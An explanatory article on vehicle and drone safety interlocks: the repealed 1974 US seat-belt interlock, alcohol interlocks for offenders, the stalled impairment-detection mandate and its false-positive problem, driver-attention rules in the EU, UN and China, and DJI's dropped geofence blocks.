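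NHTSA designed the interlock to defeat those tricks. From 15 August 1973, a new car without automatic protection could start only if the driver was in the seat and the front belts were latched or pulled out by more than four inches. A belt that was already buckled when the driver sat down did not count. If somebody unfastened a belt during the trip, a warning sounded but the engine kept running.

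The interlock raised seat belt use at first. Researchers watched traffic at 138 sites in six metropolitan areas and found that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore a belt, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer. A survey of 19 cities found 67% and 28%, respectively. But the Transportation Research Board reports that the gain shrank as owners disconnected the device or found ways around it.

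NHTSA had some warning of this. In the only study it had funded beforehand, rental-car drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock and about 50% with only a buzzer, a difference that could have been due to chance. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system in their own car. People are less likely to tamper with a rental car, so the study probably underestimated the problem.

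Drivers had practical complaints as well as political ones. They couldn't idle the engine or move the car a few metres up the drive without buckling up. A dog or a heavy bag on the passenger seat could count as an unbelted passenger. Carmakers had only about six months' notice to install the device, and even people who buckled up ran into bugs, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

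Congress received many angry letters. The House voted 339 to 49 to repeal the interlock requirement, as Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* reported. In October 1974, about 14 months after the rule took effect, President Gerald Ford signed a law that ended it. The White House's *Statement by the President* (1974) praises the aim of the interlock but calls the device an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual".

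The new law also barred NHTSA from requiring a buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. The agency chose a chime of four to eight seconds, apparently without any evidence for that length. When researchers tested the eight-second version in rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers wore both belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

The threat of a fine eventually got Americans to buckle up. In 1984, when 14% of people wore seat belts, New York passed the first state law requiring their use. By 1992, 42 states had such laws and belt use had reached 62%. Drivers could disconnect an interlock but not police enforcement, and under these laws a driver who forgot the belt could still start the car.

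The 1974 ban has softened only a little. Until 2012, a federal standard could neither require a seat-belt interlock nor accept one as a way of complying, according to the U.S. Code (2009). The current wording, in the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* (2013), still forbids NHTSA to require one. In January 2025, the agency finished a rule for longer warnings, which it expects to save about 50 lives a year. After carmakers said they needed more time to redesign and test their systems, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection, Seat Belt Reminder Systems* (2026) postponed the deadline to September 2028, by which time the short chime will have been the federal minimum for more than 53 years.

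### Breath tests for convicted drivers

Alcohol interlocks have lasted much longer, mostly in the cars of people convicted of drunk driving. The driver blows into a tube, and the car won't start if the breath contains too much alcohol. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* gives a typical limit of 0.025% alcohol in the blood, less than a third of the usual American legal limit of 0.08%. Most devices also require further tests during the trip, partly because a sober friend could have taken the first one. If the driver fails a test while the car is moving, the device usually sets off the horn or lights and records the failure. It doesn't cut the engine, for the same reason that a seat switch shouldn't.

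*Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* describes two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), which found that interlocks reduce repeat drunk-driving offences by about 64% while they are installed. In all but one of the evaluations, the benefit disappeared after removal. Drivers whom the interlock often locks out are more likely to reoffend later, so a court could use the lockout record to decide who should keep the device for longer.

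The 64% reduction applies only to offenders who have an interlock. When courts offer a choice between an interlock and a short licence suspension, only 10% to 20% of offenders choose the interlock. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 offenders would otherwise reoffend within a year. If all 1,000 had interlocks, about 36 would reoffend. If only 200 had them, and those 200 were typical of the group, about 87 of the 1,000 would reoffend. Courts can get more offenders to choose the interlock by making the alternative worse, for example by replacing the short suspension with house arrest.

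Offenders who choose an interlock may be more willing to follow rules than those who don't, which would make the device look more effective than it is. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that studies consistently find a large effect on rearrests. But it rates the devices only "possibly beneficial" because the studies are observational and the evidence on crashes is insufficient.

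Comparisons between states avoid some of this problem, since they count everybody on the road. *Motor Vehicle Safety* summarises two of them. Teoh and colleagues found that states requiring interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers had 26% fewer drivers over the legal limit in fatal crashes than states with no such law. Laws covering only repeat offenders were associated with a 9% reduction. Kaufman and colleagues found 15% fewer alcohol-related deaths where the law covered every conviction. States that pass strict interlock laws may also police drunk driving harder, so some of these reductions may have other causes. Still, if the devices work, one would expect broader laws to show larger reductions, as they did.

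### Alcohol detection in every new car

In November 2021, Congress passed a much more ambitious requirement in Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act. It told the Department of Transportation to require all new passenger cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology may measure alcohol directly or infer impairment from how the person drives, but it must work passively, so drivers would not have to blow into anything.

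The final rule was due by November 2024, though the law allows an extension of up to three years. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and has not yet proposed a rule. In one of the two BlueCruise crashes, the Ford's driver was drunk. In its March 2026 report on the crashes, the NTSB concluded that the missed deadline "continues to expose the public to dangers posed by impaired drivers". It had urged NHTSA to put available technology into cars quickly instead of pursuing standards that might be unachievable.

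NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, explains the delay. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. A federal standard also needs an objective test that carmakers can use to determine in advance whether their cars will pass. Testers can't rely on having equally drunk people for every test, so NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath.

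The biggest obstacle is accuracy. NHTSA warns that even a system that is right 99.9% of the time could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes a year. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, so if every car had the system and it wrongly stopped one sober trip in 1,000, it would make about 227 million mistakes a year, which is more than NHTSA's estimate.

NHTSA also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. That is about one trip in 1,800, so sober drivers would outnumber drunk ones among the people the system stopped:

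| Sober trips wrongly stopped | False stops a year | Drunk trips stopped a year | Share of stops that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 227 million | About 127 million | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23 million | About 127 million | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 million | About 127 million | 2% |

The estimate of drunk trips is rough, and these figures assume that the system catches nearly all of them. But they show why carmakers object to error rates that sound tiny. In 2024, their trade association told regulators that one false positive in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of sober people from driving each day (Carrier Management, 2026). Using the numbers above, the total would be about 62,000 a day.

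The possible benefit is also very large. In 2023, 12,429 Americans died in crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit, about 30% of all road deaths. A false stop is usually an inconvenience, and a driver could perhaps clear it with a second test. It could be much worse for somebody fleeing a fire or driving to a hospital, so the design of the override matters nearly as much as the sensor's accuracy.

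NHTSA has not decided what a car should do if it detects impairment during a trip, when stopping in a traffic lane could be dangerous.

### The "kill switch" dispute

The law describes equipment that detects impairment and acts within the car. It does not call for a remote control, although opponents' name for the technology, "kill switch", suggests that somebody else could turn off the car. Hughes (2026), in *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027*, dismisses the rumour that the government will remotely switch off cars in 2027. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a campaign group that supports the law, says in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that the law does not authorise anybody to collect or share driver data, and that the group rejects any technology that would give the police access.

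This is a better answer to the claim about remote control than to the worry about privacy. Data collection could still happen even if the law doesn't authorise it, and NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the issues it has to resolve before proposing a rule. The Reason Foundation's *Examining ignition kill switch mandates for technology that isn’t ready* makes the more practical objection that simpler measures against drunk driving would be more cost-effective.

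On 22 January 2026, the House voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Representative Thomas Massie to cut off funding for the rule (Hoodline, 2026). The mandate remains law, but no car has to comply with it. Fix (2026), an opponent of the mandate, complains in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* that NHTSA had still issued no regulations in late October. Even supporters expect no decision before 2027, and carmakers would then have another two or three years to install the equipment.

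### Rules on attention

Europe and China have been quicker to regulate driver attention, partly because their rules begin with warnings. Since July 2024, the European Union has required new car models to warn distracted drivers, and since July 2026 the requirement has covered every new car, whether or not it has any automation. UN Regulation No. 171 covers only cars with Level 2 systems, and it applies in countries that use UN vehicle rules, which do not include the United States. In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it calls combined driver assistance.

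| Rule | Dates | When the car must warn | If the driver doesn't respond | Can the driver turn off the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | New models from July 2024, all new cars from July 2026 | After 3.5 seconds looking away at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h | The warning continues | Yes, but it comes back on at the next start |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | In force since September 2024 | After 5 seconds looking away | Stronger warnings, then the car stops itself | Only by turning off the assistance |
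| China's draft standard | Planned for new models from January 2027 | When hands leave the wheel or eyes leave the road for too long | Stronger warnings, then the car stops itself | Only by turning off the assistance |

The EU rule covers the most drivers but is the least strict. The system never slows the car, and drivers can silence its chime for the rest of the trip. Many probably will if they find it annoying, especially if it goes off when they check a mirror or a junction. The rule also requires the system's data to stay within the car.

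Regulation No. 171 works more like an interlock. A driver who persistently ignores the warnings loses the assistance until the car is restarted, and the Chinese draft also provides for a temporary lockout. But the UN regulation has the same five-second limit that BlueCruise had in the San Antonio crash, and a lockout does little to stop drivers who glance up just often enough to avoid the warnings.

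No American federal rule requires driver monitoring in a Level 2 car. NHTSA has required automatic emergency braking, which could limit the damage when a driver isn't looking. But in November 2026 it proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to 2031, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). NHTSA's administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. There was no public revolt against automatic braking, so a safety requirement can be delayed for years even when drivers don't mind it.

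### DJI's invisible fences

DJI, a Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, voluntarily built the best-known interlock on civil drones. The drone compared its satellite position with a built-in map of restricted areas. Near the runways of a major airport, the motors would not start, and a drone approaching from outside stopped at the boundary. In less sensitive areas, a pilot with a verified account could unlock the drone through the app. For the most restricted zones, the pilot had to send DJI proof of permission and wait for approval.

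The interlock was software and depended on an accurate map and a good satellite signal. It could stop a careless beginner from launching beside a runway, but not someone who modified the software or bought another brand. It also blocked authorized flights. A fire service with official permission to fly near an airport could have to wait for a private company to unlock its drone.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced the blocks in the United States with warnings. Its app now shows the FAA's airspace data, and a pilot who enters a formerly blocked area sees an alert they can dismiss. DJI argued that this matched the FAA's principle that the operator is responsible for a flight, and that the authorities now had a better tool in Remote ID, which broadcasts a drone's identity and position. It had made a similar change in Europe the year before.

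The timing looked bad because four days earlier a small drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles and made a hole in its wing. DJI said it had planned the change well before the collision. Critics, including the company's former head of policy, worried about pilots who didn't know the rules and had relied on the drone to stop them. Remote ID can help the police find such a pilot afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the flight.

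DJI's decision removed the blocks from most consumer drones in the United States without a vote or a public consultation. It broke no FAA rule, because the FAA had never required this safeguard. Part 107 makes the pilot responsible for staying out of restricted airspace. EU rules require many camera drones to have "geo-awareness", which warns the pilot about restricted zones but need not block the flight. China requires an electronic fence under a national standard that took effect in June 2024.

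### Why some requirements last

Whether a requirement lasts seems to depend a great deal on how many people the device inconveniences, though these cases come from different countries and decades and can't prove it. Since 1968, American cars with automatic transmissions have had to have another interlock, which keeps the engine from starting while the car is in gear. Hardly anybody has complained about it, because drivers don't want to start a car that way. When the seat-belt interlock arrived, roughly seven in ten drivers didn't wear a belt, so it stopped most drivers from starting their cars as they normally did. The same device would bother far fewer people today. Even so, The Day reports that only 32% of people in a later survey favoured one, while more than 80% favoured stronger reminders.

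Alcohol interlocks for offenders burden a small group who have lost some public sympathy and whose alternative is often losing their licence. Because the group is small, errors also do less damage. If 300,000 offenders each make four trips a day and the device wrongly blocks one trip in 10,000, it will strand 120 people a day. If every American car had the same device, the figure would again be about 62,000, and most of those people would never have driven drunk.

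The owner of a 1974 car could disconnect the interlock at home, and nobody checked. An offender's alcohol interlock keeps a record, and a technician who inspects it can report tampering to the court. DJI's blocks were hard for an ordinary owner to remove but easy for DJI. Any safeguard that a manufacturer provides voluntarily and controls by software has this weakness. A law that requires a device therefore also has to specify who may change it and who will inspect it.

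This favours using interlocks on paid supervisors. A train driver can't remove the vigilance pedal, and the railway has its own reasons to keep it working. Robotaxi staff, safety operators and commercial drone crews are in a similar position, as long as someone outside the company checks that the employer hasn't made the device less strict to save money.

The private owner of a Level 2 car has more in common with the motorist of 1974, whose seat-belt interlock kept the car from moving if the driver was unbelted. But an attention interlock only has to withhold the automation, so the owner can still drive manually.
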